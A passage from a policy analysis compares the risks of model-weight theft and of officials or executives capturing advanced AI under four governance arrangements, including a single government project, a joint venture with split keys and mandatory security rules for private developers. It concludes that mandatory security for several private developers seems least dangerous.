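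| Loss from capture | Serious, but courts and voters can recover | Possibly the permanent end of democracy |

Different guesses produce very different thresholds. A supporter might expect partnership to cut the risk of theft from 80 to 20 per cent and raise the risk of capture from 5 to 7 per cent, a threshold of 30. A critic might expect the risk of theft to fall only from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk of capture to rise from 2 to 12 per cent, a threshold of 1.5. Someone who thinks capture would be five times as bad as theft should accept partnership on the supporter's estimates and refuse it on the critic's.

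The rise in capture affects the result most. In the original example, even perfect security against theft would raise the threshold only from 8 to 10, while a firewall that held the rise in capture to 1 point would raise it to 40. Once help with security has removed most of the risk of theft, designers should therefore put more effort into limiting officials' access than into reducing the remaining risk of theft.

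The rule must also include the risk of capture by company leaders. If partnership made a takeover by executives 5 percentage points less likely, that reduction would cancel the extra risk from officials in the original example. Partnership would then be the less dangerous choice however bad capture was. Aschenbrenner holds roughly this view.

### What the rule leaves out

A theft could make capture more likely by frightening Congress or the president into taking over the remaining developers. Suppose one theft in 20 led to capture. That would add 2.5 points to the risk of capture without partnership, where the chance of theft is 50 per cent, but only half a point with partnership, where it is 10 per cent. Partnership would then raise the risk of capture by 3 points instead of 5, and the threshold would rise from 8 to about 13. Capture could also make theft more likely, if new leaders replaced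 competent security staff with loyal ones.

Capture may be irreversible as well. A stolen model becomes outdated, but officials who used AI to stay in power could block any later change to the arrangement. Some people would therefore refuse to accept more than a certain chance of capture, whatever they gained in security. Gladstone AI answers that the harm from theft could also be permanent, if it allowed the Chinese leadership to build superintelligence first and dominate everyone else.

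The chance of theft depends on the number of projects as well as the security of each. If each of four developers had a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. A single project would be less likely to suffer a theft unless its importance attracted attacks that pushed its own risk above 34 per cent. This is possible, since Forethought thinks China would try harder to steal from a central project. Four developers would also lose less if one site were sabotaged, and a thief who took the least secure developer's model might get an inferior one.

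### If a hostile government takes over

Every arrangement also has to work under governments its designers did not choose, including a hostile successor, meaning an administration willing to use AI against its domestic opponents. Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States would need a government project "regardless of the Administration" and expected one by 2027 or 2028. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, so the people who set up such a project might control it for only a year or two.

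A single government-led project depends on the government being competent and on its leaders respecting limits when nobody can match their AI. The arrangement would be unacceptable under a hostile successor government, which would inherit the weights, the guards and the staff on its first day, with no comparable developer outside its control. The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes might not prevent this. One of her models for it is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

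A joint venture depends on the government honouring its agreements with companies and allies. In Belfield's version, a hostile successor could stop consulting the allies and keep the machines. The arrangement would be much safer if companies and allied governments each held part of a key needed to run the model, so that American officials could not use it alone. Splitting the key would slow decisions in a crisis, and American agencies might refuse to join on those terms.

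Mandatory security rules for private developers depend on regulators who are competent and fair. A hostile later administration could fail a company on inspection to punish it for refusing a request, much as the Pentagon used a supply-chain label against Anthropic. The company could sue, and its competitors could keep operating. Officials might shut the company down this way, but that would not automatically give them its model. The arrangement could remain acceptable as long as courts stayed independent and inspectors could not log in to developers' systems.

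Private development with outside advice involves the government least. A hostile successor government could withhold warnings or use emergency powers, but it would not already have people inside the companies. This arrangement carries a higher risk of theft and puts fewer limits on executives.

Mandatory security for several private developers therefore seems the least dangerous of the four arrangements. It could remove much of the risk of theft without giving one group of officials every leading model. That judgement depends on whether the government can help several developers resist the strongest states at once. Forethought sees no reason in principle why it couldn't, but admits its researchers are not security experts. If the government could make only one project secure enough, a joint venture with divided keys would be the better choice, provided theft was the greater danger.
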